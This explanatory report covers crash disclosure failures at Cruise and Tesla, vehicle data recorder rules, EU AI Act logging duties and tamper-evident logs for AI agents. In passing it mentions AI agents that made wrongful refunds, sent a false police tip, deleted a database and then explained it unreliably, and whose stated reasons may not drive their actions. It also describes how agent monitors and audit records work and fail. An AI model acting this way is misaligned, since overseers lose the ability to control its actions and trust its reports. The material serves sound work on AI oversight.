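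### What regulators were and were not shown

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company-wide chat channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials that day. Cruise also had a 45-second video of the dragging from nine cameras. Managers planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself" while they focused on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact.

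California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had licensed the driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated the passenger service. Quinn Emanuel's report, as released by Cruise, gives very different accounts of the briefings:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian |
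| NHTSA | A video that broke off before the second movement. Nobody mentioned the dragging, but Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise participants recalled the full video with connection problems. The DMV said the footage ended at the first stop. Nobody mentioned the dragging |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed it |
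| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging. Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

The city officials noticed the second movement as soon as the video played properly. The other agencies had not seen it, so they could not ask about it. Cruise could time its car's movements to a hundredth of a second but had no reliable record of its own briefing. It later searched the presenter's computer but could not establish which video it had shown the DMV.

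In its next, more precise request, the DMV asked for all nine camera views from 60 seconds before contact until the police told Cruise's remote staff to disable the car. A fixed start and end leave a company less room to choose the part that suits it.

The written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. A paralegal who did not know about it drafted the first report. Two colleagues were responsible for approving the draft, and one of them, a lawyer, had discussed the dragging that morning, but the report went out without mentioning it. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked whether there was any news. He took a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition to mean that nothing had changed, and filed the same description again. Cruise first reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, after its majority owner, General Motors, pressed for a fuller account.

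NHTSA therefore had the full video on the first day, before it received a misleading report about the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* acknowledges this but still treats the report's omission as a violation, because the form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, and providing the video did not meet that requirement.

### Two findings about intent

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. CPUC pointed out in its own order that the DMV requires complete disclosure of any incident that may call a service's safety into question. The financial penalties followed in 2024:

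| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| CPUC, June | $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days |
| NHTSA, September | $1.5 million, plus regular safety reports for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors, November | $500,000, under an agreement that suspends prosecution for three years |

The CPUC counted the days on which Cruise had withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). The three penalties total about $2.1 million. The suspension was probably a heavier sanction than the penalties, since Cruise soon paused its driverless service in every city.

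Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

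Cruise had hired the investigators who found no proven intent. The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but none of the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, observed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Much of its technical analysis was blacked out in the public version. The investigations still revealed far more than Cruise had told regulators in October, and prosecutors gave the company credit for publishing them.

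### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla considered the distracted driver entirely at fault.

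To test that claim, the plaintiffs needed to know what Autopilot had detected. Tesla said it did not have the data. The Spokesman-Review reports that the plaintiffs recovered a chip from the wrecked car and enlisted a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, to decode it. He worked on a forensic copy to keep the original unchanged.

He found the file within minutes. According to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, the file was marked for deletion, and the chip also held confirmation that Tesla had received a copy moments after the crash. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the company said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data were there.

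The deletion mark is weak evidence of concealment, because a car may routinely clear files after uploading them. The upload confirmation proves that Tesla's original answer was false, but not that anyone knew it was false.

The Particle News summary *Tesla Hit With $243 Million Verdict After Hacker Recovers Deleted Autopilot Crash* reports that Autopilot had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while plotting a path through the parked Chevrolet. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds, which is very little time for a driver who is looking for a phone. A car that brakes hard at once on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop, so a prompt response by the system might have made a large difference. The data showed that Autopilot had detected the obstacle, but could not settle who was responsible for responding.

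In August 2025, the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla. Michigan Public (2025) reports that it set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) calls this a departure from earlier cases, in which Tesla had successfully put all the blame on drivers. The jury ruled on the crash, not on Tesla's handling of the data, so nobody can say how much the missing file affected the award.

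The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In July, while Tesla's appeal was pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would owe about $170 million instead of $243 million.

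Few such cases produce this kind of public record. In September 2026, as 凤凰网 also reports, Tesla reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash that killed the driver of a Model S, which hit a fire engine while on Autopilot. In June, it had settled a case about a pedestrian's death. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial, but it can also keep the car's data out of open court.

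### What recorders must store, and who may read them

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash. Federal rules do not require US carmakers to fit one, but any recorder fitted in an ordinary car must store at least 15 items, including speed, braking, use of the accelerator, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and airbag deployment. A change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds usually triggers recording. The long-standing rule requires data from the five seconds before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for later models. If a frontal airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting.

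The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of these data to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. Carmakers must ensure a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. UN Regulation 160 sets similar technical requirements in the countries that apply it and leaves access to national law. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

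These recorders capture what the car did, but not what its software detected. In the Florida crash, a standard recorder could show the speed and the driver's use of the pedals, but not the distances at which Autopilot had detected the Chevrolet and the pedestrian.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. It logs the time and type of certain events, such as switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a serious failure. These records help investigators establish whether the person or the system was driving. A note to the regulation suggests room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. Once the storage is full, new entries may replace the oldest. National law determines who may read the records.

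California's vehicle code requires more of driverless cars. They must save sensor data in read-only form from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

None of these minimum requirements would have guaranteed a record of the dragging in San Francisco. California's 30 seconds end at the collision, and the dragging came afterwards. The usual trigger for an event data recorder would probably not have fired either. Exponent reports a peak deceleration of 1.17 g after contact. Even if the car had kept that up for the full 150 milliseconds, its speed would have changed too little:

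```
1.17 × 9.81 m/s² × 0.15 s ≈ 1.7 m/s ≈ 6.2 km/h   (threshold: 8 km/h)
```

A heavy car barely slows when it hits a person, so a recording trigger designed for collisions between cars can miss the crashes that are worst for pedestrians. Investigators could reconstruct this crash because Cruise, for its own purposes, recorded much more than the minimum.

The duty to report crashes is separate from the duty to record them. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that assists with both steering and speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had one day to file the first report and ten days to update it, and had to add any important new information the following month. NHTSA can treat each day of non-compliance as a separate violation.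 An amendment in June 2025 extended the first deadline to five days for the more serious crashes and moved many less serious ones to a monthly report. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, so the public may be unable to read it. This is the part of the report that Cruise left incomplete.

### Which of these conditions exist for language-model agents

Speed and distance mean the same thing in every car, so an outside expert can check a company's account against those records. An agent's transcript can hold far more than a crash recorder, but no comparable standard lists what every agent must store. For the refund agent, a useful minimum would be the model's version, its inputs, every tool call with its time and result, and every decision by a monitor or an employee.

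The model's reasoning is a less reliable record than the Cruise software's stored data. The Cruise software stored "side impact" and used that value to select the next manoeuvre. A model's stated reason may have much less influence on what it does next, as Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 suggested.

Agents also lack a general trigger for saving records. A wrongful refund looks like any other refund until someone complains. Some events are clear enough to trigger saving automatically, such as a blocked action, a deleted database or contact with an unfamiliar server. But Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, and a recorder that saved only the moments around an alarm would not have kept the record. An operator that wants to investigate such cases has to keep whole transcripts for months, including any private information customers wrote in them.

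Some AI systems are subject to disclosure duties, but these are narrower than the crash-reporting order. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a shop's AI agent paying the wrong customers. The EU's AI Act imposes other duties, including rules on logging.

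The Florida plaintiffs also had the wrecked car, which held a second copy of the data. A customer who loses money because of an agent has no such hardware. The transcript is on computers belonging to the shop or its suppliers, and if they say it no longer exists, the customer may be unable to prove otherwise. An outside party could hold a copy of the full record, made as the agent works and protected from later changes, so that a court would not have to rely on the shop's answer.

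## The logging rules of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls a company that puts a system on the market under its own name a provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. If a haulage firm rents ranking software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. Providers and deployers keep the logs themselves, and no outside party has to hold a copy.

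### From recording events to reporting incidents

Article 12 concerns the design of the system. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The official wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires them to be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
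- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

Article 12 specifies what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares the faces of people in a station with a watch list. These systems must at least be able to record when each use started and ended, which reference database they searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to record faces that matched nobody. This protects passers-by, but a company that stores only the minimum can't check later whether the system overlooked someone.

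Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, quotes Article 19 and the log-keeping paragraph of Article 26. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. Six months can be too short for harm that people discover late. Anthropic found its January intrusion after about seven months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

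Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the haulage firm has reason to think that the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it.

Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use the results to check that the systems still comply with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how a system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces that use the system.

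Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination in hiring could therefore count. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, they don't speed up detection. Most of the delay over Claude's false police tip came before Anthropic knew about it.

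### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The first category covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasoning. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so software that ranks applicants will rarely qualify.

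Most general-purpose agents are not automatically high-risk, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold for writing programs or answering email has no purpose on the list, so the Replit agent and the refund agent would fall outside the logging rules, whatever damage they could do. But if the haulage firm sets a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to ensure that the system can keep logs. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents, but Article 12 applies to systems and not to models on their own.

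The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cooley, a law firm, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the original dates. Its text sets these dates for Articles 12, 19 and 26:

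| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

This change does not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. The two articles will still have little effect before the same dates, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems start only then.

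The amendment also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Ranking software that the vendor sold in 2026 could therefore remain in use without these logs for years, and a dispute over the logs might depend on whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

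The amended Act also strengthens the AI Office, a body within the Commission. With some exceptions, the office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. It can inspect premises, copy records, order companies to retain data, and fine them for incorrect or incomplete answers. A company that wrongly told the office it had no data, as Tesla told the victims' lawyers in Florida, would risk such a fine.

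### The two draft standards

Technical standards give companies more detail than Article 12 does. They are voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logging. Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act.

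CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version circulated by the European Committee for Standardization, sorts the triggers for an entry into three groups. The examples on the right apply them to ranking software:

| Trigger | Included in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes | The software cannot read a page of a CV |
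| Automated monitoring | Signs of an attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | Scores for one group of applicants fall over several months |
| Human oversight | Interventions by people | A recruiter moves an applicant up the list |

A log entry can consist of a time, a source, an event-type code, the data and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association, adds that entries about errors must record how the system handled them, for example whether it tried again or passed the problem to a person. Providers choose which events to log according to risk.

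CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, such as a required human review that nobody carried out. It also ties the amount of logging to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months.

The European draft uses "traceability" in a narrow sense. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version that was sold and within its intended purpose. A system can meet this requirement and still produce bad results, such as ranking a good applicant too low.

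Both standards were still drafts when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May. According to its listings, CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of the international one on 14 June 2027. That would leave providers of recruitment software about six months before their duties begin. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the first AI Act standard to be cited in the Official Journal concerns quality management rather than logging, and dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026.

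### The log of one rejected application

Suppose 140 people apply to the haulage firm for a job as an accountant, and applicant 417 receives a rejection the same day. The invented log below uses the parts of an entry from the international draft, and its content resembles the fields that AESIA suggests for software that evaluates staff for promotion.

| Time | Source | Event | Data | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
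| 09:12:04 | Upload form | Application received | Applicant 417, CV stored as file 8841 | Normal |
| 09:12:09 | CV reader | Input error | Page 2 unreadable, continued with pages 1 and 3 | Warning |
| 09:12:11 | Ranking model 3.2 | Score produced | 61 out of 100 | Normal |
| 16:00:00 | Ranking model 3.2 | List produced | 140 applicants, 417 in 58th place | Normal |
| 16:05:41 | Recruiter 7 | List opened | Top 20 applicants displayed | Normal |
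| 16:11:20 | Recruiter 7 | Decision | Other 120 applicants rejected together, reason left blank | Normal |
| 16:11:22 | Email service | Message sent | Rejection sent to 417 | Normal |

These entries answer several questions that applicant 417 or an authority might ask:

- **Which version of the software scored her?** Version 3.2.
- **Did it read her whole application?** No, it continued without page 2.
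- **Who rejected her?** Recruiter 7, in a single step with 119 other people.
- **Did the recruiter open her application first?** Apparently not, provided that the system logs every time someone opens one.

Other questions remain open:

- **Why did she score 61, and would page 2 have changed that?** The log gives only the result. If the vendor kept version 3.2 and the CV, it could run the software again with the missing page, much as Anthropic reran its transcripts.
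- **Did the recruiter know about the missing page?** The log proves that the software produced a warning, but not that anyone saw it.
- **How far did the recruiter rely on the ranking?** The recruiter decided 5 minutes and 39 seconds after opening the list, or 2.4 seconds per applicant. That suggests heavy reliance, but the recruiter may have read some applications elsewhere.
- **Does the software disadvantage women?** One decision cannot settle this. Over a year, the firm might find that it invited 72 of 600 men and 28 of 400 women, or 12 and 7 percent. That would justify an investigation, but the firm can calculate it only if it knows the applicants' sex.

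### How much the law leaves to providers

Article 12 would not clearly require the vendor to record all seven entries. It requires that the system be able to record relevant events, and the provider largely decides which events are relevant. A vendor that didn't record when the recruiter opened the list could argue that its log still served the three purposes. Applicant 417 would then lose the best evidence of a hasty decision.

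One practical argument for this freedom is that no single list would suit both recruitment software and an insulin pump. The international draft also warns that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. It would require them to explain and justify their logging criteria in the technical documentation, so that an authority could challenge them. AESIA suggests that companies consider, for each measure against a known risk, whether they need a record to prove that the measure worked.

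Logs from different vendors may be hard to compare, unlike those from vehicle recorders, which record a fixed list of measurements. The Act's rule for biometric systems requires a short list of entries and allows others to be added. Lawmakers could do the same for recruitment systems, starting with the outcome of each decision, the model version and the person responsible.

Much of the remaining detail will come from the standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive first round to speed up publication. Comments from that round would then wait for the next version. If the bodies use this shortcut for the logging standard, the published text could still contain weaknesses that reviewers have already noticed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission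 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness in how these organisations work.

### Recording how people rely on a system

The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI systems decide together. Many serious failures, it argues, come from confusion over who is in charge or from oversight that nobody really exercises. It proposes a minimum set of additional records:

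- when authority passes between a person and the system
- the role that the system is supposed to have, and the role it has in practice
- the points at which a person checks its work
- attempts to correct misunderstandings
- signs of whether the person and the system are working from the same information
- who owns the final decision

In the haulage firm's case, the vendor might describe the software as an aid to recruiters. If recruiters reject everyone below 20th place without opening their applications, the software in practice makes the selection. Recording both the software's described role and its actual role would make the difference visible.

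The paper applies its proposal to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, and a tribunal held the airline responsible because he had reasonably relied on the answer. The harm came from that reliance, which a log of the chatbot's messages would not record. However, the customer could use his own screenshot to prove what the chatbot had told him, and such a chatbot would not be high-risk under the Act. The case therefore illustrates the problem better than it supports the paper's reading of Article 12.

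That reading is disputable. If traceability has only the meaning given in the European draft, a log can comply without recording how much a recruiter trusted the ranking. But the third purpose in Article 12 is to help deployers monitor the system in use, and the haulage firm can hardly do that without knowing how its recruiters use it. The international draft already includes human interventions among its triggers, and AESIA's example includes the reasons for decisions. The standards bodies have also put human oversight into a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, on which DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments until 7 October.

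Extra fields may not reveal how people decide. A recruiter who must enter a reason before rejecting someone may type "insufficient experience" every time, which can be as unreliable as the Replit agent's explanation of the deletion. Times and clicks are harder to invent, but they also let an employer monitor its recruiters closely.

### Logs and privacy law

EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a given purpose and to delete it once that purpose ends. A complete log of applicant 417's case would include her CV, her score and any notes about her. This data could help her prove unfair treatment, but it could also embarrass her if it leaked, and the firm would hold similar files on 139 other people.

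The Act gives privacy law priority over the six-month minimum where the two conflict, but leaves companies to work out how this applies in each case. Companies can reduce the conflict through the design of their logs. The log above contains an applicant number and a file number, so the firm can store the CV separately and let fewer people open it. The international draft also allows companies to remove identifying details or limit what they record. These methods make errors harder to investigate later. Once the firm deletes file 8841, it can still use the log to prove that the software missed page 2, but nobody can find out whether the page mattered.

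Checking for discrimination is harder still, because it may require data that a company would otherwise avoid collecting, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. For example, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside investigator who arrives later may have to rely on the company's own summary of the test.

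### No requirement for tamper-evident records

Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, which would show whether someone had altered or deleted an entry. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation by outsiders, but this does not cover the vendor or the haulage firm.

The guidance goes somewhat further. AESIA lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of good record-keeping, so unauthorised users should not be able to change a log. The international draft requires organisations to identify what protection their logs need, and mentions that logging can include checks for tampering. The European draft has a clause on protecting logs. Protection against unauthorised changes does not prevent administrators who are authorised to edit the database from altering the logs.

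The wording of Article 12 alone would allow the vendor to keep its log in an ordinary database. If applicant 417 sued the firm, an employee could delete the warning about page 2, and the remaining six entries would look complete. A hash chain, which mathematically ties each entry to the one before it, can make such a deletion detectable.

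## Logs that reveal tampering, and what they still miss

A hash chain could reveal that someone had deleted the warning about applicant 417's missing page, but it could not show whether the log had ever contained everything that mattered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats protection against alteration as one of five conditions a record must meet before anyone can use it to judge an agent.

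They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with its rules and, if it did not, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this and lets an auditor see that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, however well aligned its model is. If the software around a perfectly aligned model keeps poor records, an auditor still has nothing to check.

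| Condition | The auditor's question | How the refund agent's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a refund without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that the monitor refused |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | It has no field for an employee's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that paid, but not the one that gave the order |
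| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An employee can edit it unnoticed |

Without the approval field, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, and more entries of the same kind would not help. Omitting a single field can make it impossible to determine compliance with a whole class of rules.

### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues argue that public agent software is far from meeting these conditions, citing a scan of six well-known open-source projects by Agent Audit, a tool from their own group. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure the projects'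 logs. Raw counts can also mislead. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, another of the group's tools, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice, since a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. Even if those attacks had been a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

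Nian and colleagues then ask what an auditor can recover once the logs are gone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the keys can look for these biases in the final text and infer which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the correct agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to 21.5–24.5 percent, while competing methods reached at most 4.2 percent.

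This identifies the author, but it cannot restore a refund amount that nobody recorded, and it works only if the operator planted the patterns beforehand. Signing an old log has a similar limit, because a signature added on Friday can't show whether someone changed the log on Thursday.

The researchers' own group built all three tools and has not yet carried out a complete audit of any deployed system. Their results are good evidence that trustworthy recording is practical, but they provide much less evidence about how often an audit would reach a verdict.

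### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it. A toy version with three-digit fingerprints is enough to follow by hand. Suppose the refund agent pays three customers, and the log starts from a fingerprint of 0:

```
fingerprint = last three digits of (37 × previous fingerprint + amount)

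entry 1   refund  60     37 ×   0 +  60 =     60   →  060
entry 2   refund 180     37 ×  60 + 180 =  2,400   →  400
entry 3   refund  45     37 × 400 +  45 = 14,845   →  845
```

An employee who has pocketed 100 euros changes the second refund from 180 to 80. An auditor repeats the calculation:

```
entry 2   refund  80     37 ×  60 +  80 =  2,300   →  300   stored: 400
```

The check fails. If the employee also replaces the stored 400 with 300, it fails one entry later:

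```
entry 3   refund  45     37 × 300 +  45 = 11,145   →  145   stored: 845
```

But the employee can also replace 845 with 145, and then the whole chain passes the check. The rule for calculating fingerprints is public, so anyone who can rewrite every entry from the altered one onwards can produce a consistent false history.

The shop can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its accountant, at the end of each day. The accountant does not need to see the log. When the shop later presents a chain that ends in 145, the accountant's note of 845 exposes the change.

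The toy rule is too weak for real use, because a refund of 1,180 euros would also give 400. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long, and rely on the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey combined a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. They had in mind devices such as an electronic wallet, which an attacker might capture and which contacts the bank only occasionally. The wallet and the bank share a starting key. After writing each entry, the wallet hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An attacker who captures the wallet finds only the current key and cannot work out the earlier ones, so he cannot forge earlier entries. The bank can recalculate every key from the first one and will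 notice forged or missing entries when the wallet next makes contact.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested such protections one layer at a time by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only the edit and the deletion of the final entry, because there was no later entry to check against. It never revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. After the researchers recorded fingerprints on a public blockchain, they detected every fork.

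Lodging fingerprints for 100,000 actions in batches of 100 has a projected cost of $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, against $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An accountant or a timestamping service would also work if both sides of a future dispute already trust it. With a public blockchain, they don't need to agree on a third party in advance. Either way, each fingerprint protects only the entries that came before it. At one action per second, with batches of 100, an intruder can still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of history.

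### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check a single refund against a fingerprint in a plain chain, an auditor may have to work through every entry between the two. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs:

```
                  ABCD        lodged with the outsider
                /      \
             AB          CD
            /  \        /  \
           A    B      C    D        fingerprints of four entries
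```

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the shop supplies that entry and the fingerprints A and CD. The auditor calculates B from the entry, combines it with A to get AB, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the lodged ABCD. Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs at most 27. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, at that size, a hash chain could require 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while the paper's tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

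The tree also helps protect privacy. Applicant 417 could check the entry about her missing page and receive only fingerprints of the other 139 applicants' entries. But if the firm loses her entry, the fingerprint proves only that something once existed.

Crosby and Wallach assumed that the organisation keeping the log might be dishonest, so their structure provides a second kind of proof, that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. People who receive fingerprints have to pass them to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor has to examine each one. If nobody examines a log, its owner can tamper with it freely, even if the mathematics is sound.

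### Four properties of a log

These techniques secure one property of a good record and contribute little or nothing to the others:

| Property | What cryptography contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Reveals changes to entries covered by a fingerprint that an outsider holds | Someone who checks |
| Complete | Reveals that someone removed an entry, but not that nobody wrote one | A record before every action, or a second source to compare |
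| True when written | Nothing | A recorder that observes the event itself |
| Intelligible | Nothing | The right fields, in a form people can search |

Records can go missing without any attacker. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed the database behind a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run. In one configuration, where the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, it lost seven decisions over five test runs that the agents' software had already received. Every chain still passed its check, because losing the newest entries leaves the links between the remaining ones intact. A lodged fingerprint would have revealed the loss only if it already covered the missing entries.

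The service normally saves the record before it gives a decision, and gives no decision if the save fails. Shaw tested this version in 70 runs with crashes, frozen processes, network failures and full disks. Among 155,946 requests, no decision reached an agent without leaving a record. Saving the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision, and on the laptop Shaw used, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before delays grew too long. That is more than enough for a shop, but perhaps not for a company with thousands of busy agents.

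Some of Shaw's records had the opposite fault. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the agent's software never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the software had stopped waiting. An entry in such a log therefore proves that the service allowed a refund, but proof that the refund was paid has to come from the payment service.

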